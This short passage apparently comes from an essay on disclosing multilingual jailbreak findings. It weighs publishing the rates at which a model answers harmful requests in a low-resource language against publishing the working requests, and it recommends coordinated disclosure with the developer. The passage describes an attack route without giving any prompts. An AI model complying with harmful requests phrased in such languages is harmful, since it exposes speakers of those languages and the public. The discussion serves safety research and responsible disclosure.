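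Keeping the rates secret probably protects people less than keeping the requests secret. A criminal who speaks L can discover in minutes that a model answers harmful requests in L, but a collection of requests that work saves real effort. Secrecy about the rates also harms L speakers, who can't demand better protection if nobody tells them that theirs is poor. But warning the developer before publication matters more for L than for English, because a fix may take longer when there is little safety data to train on. Researchers could agree on a date with the developer and the community, publish the rates then, and give the requests only to people with a good reason to repeat the test.
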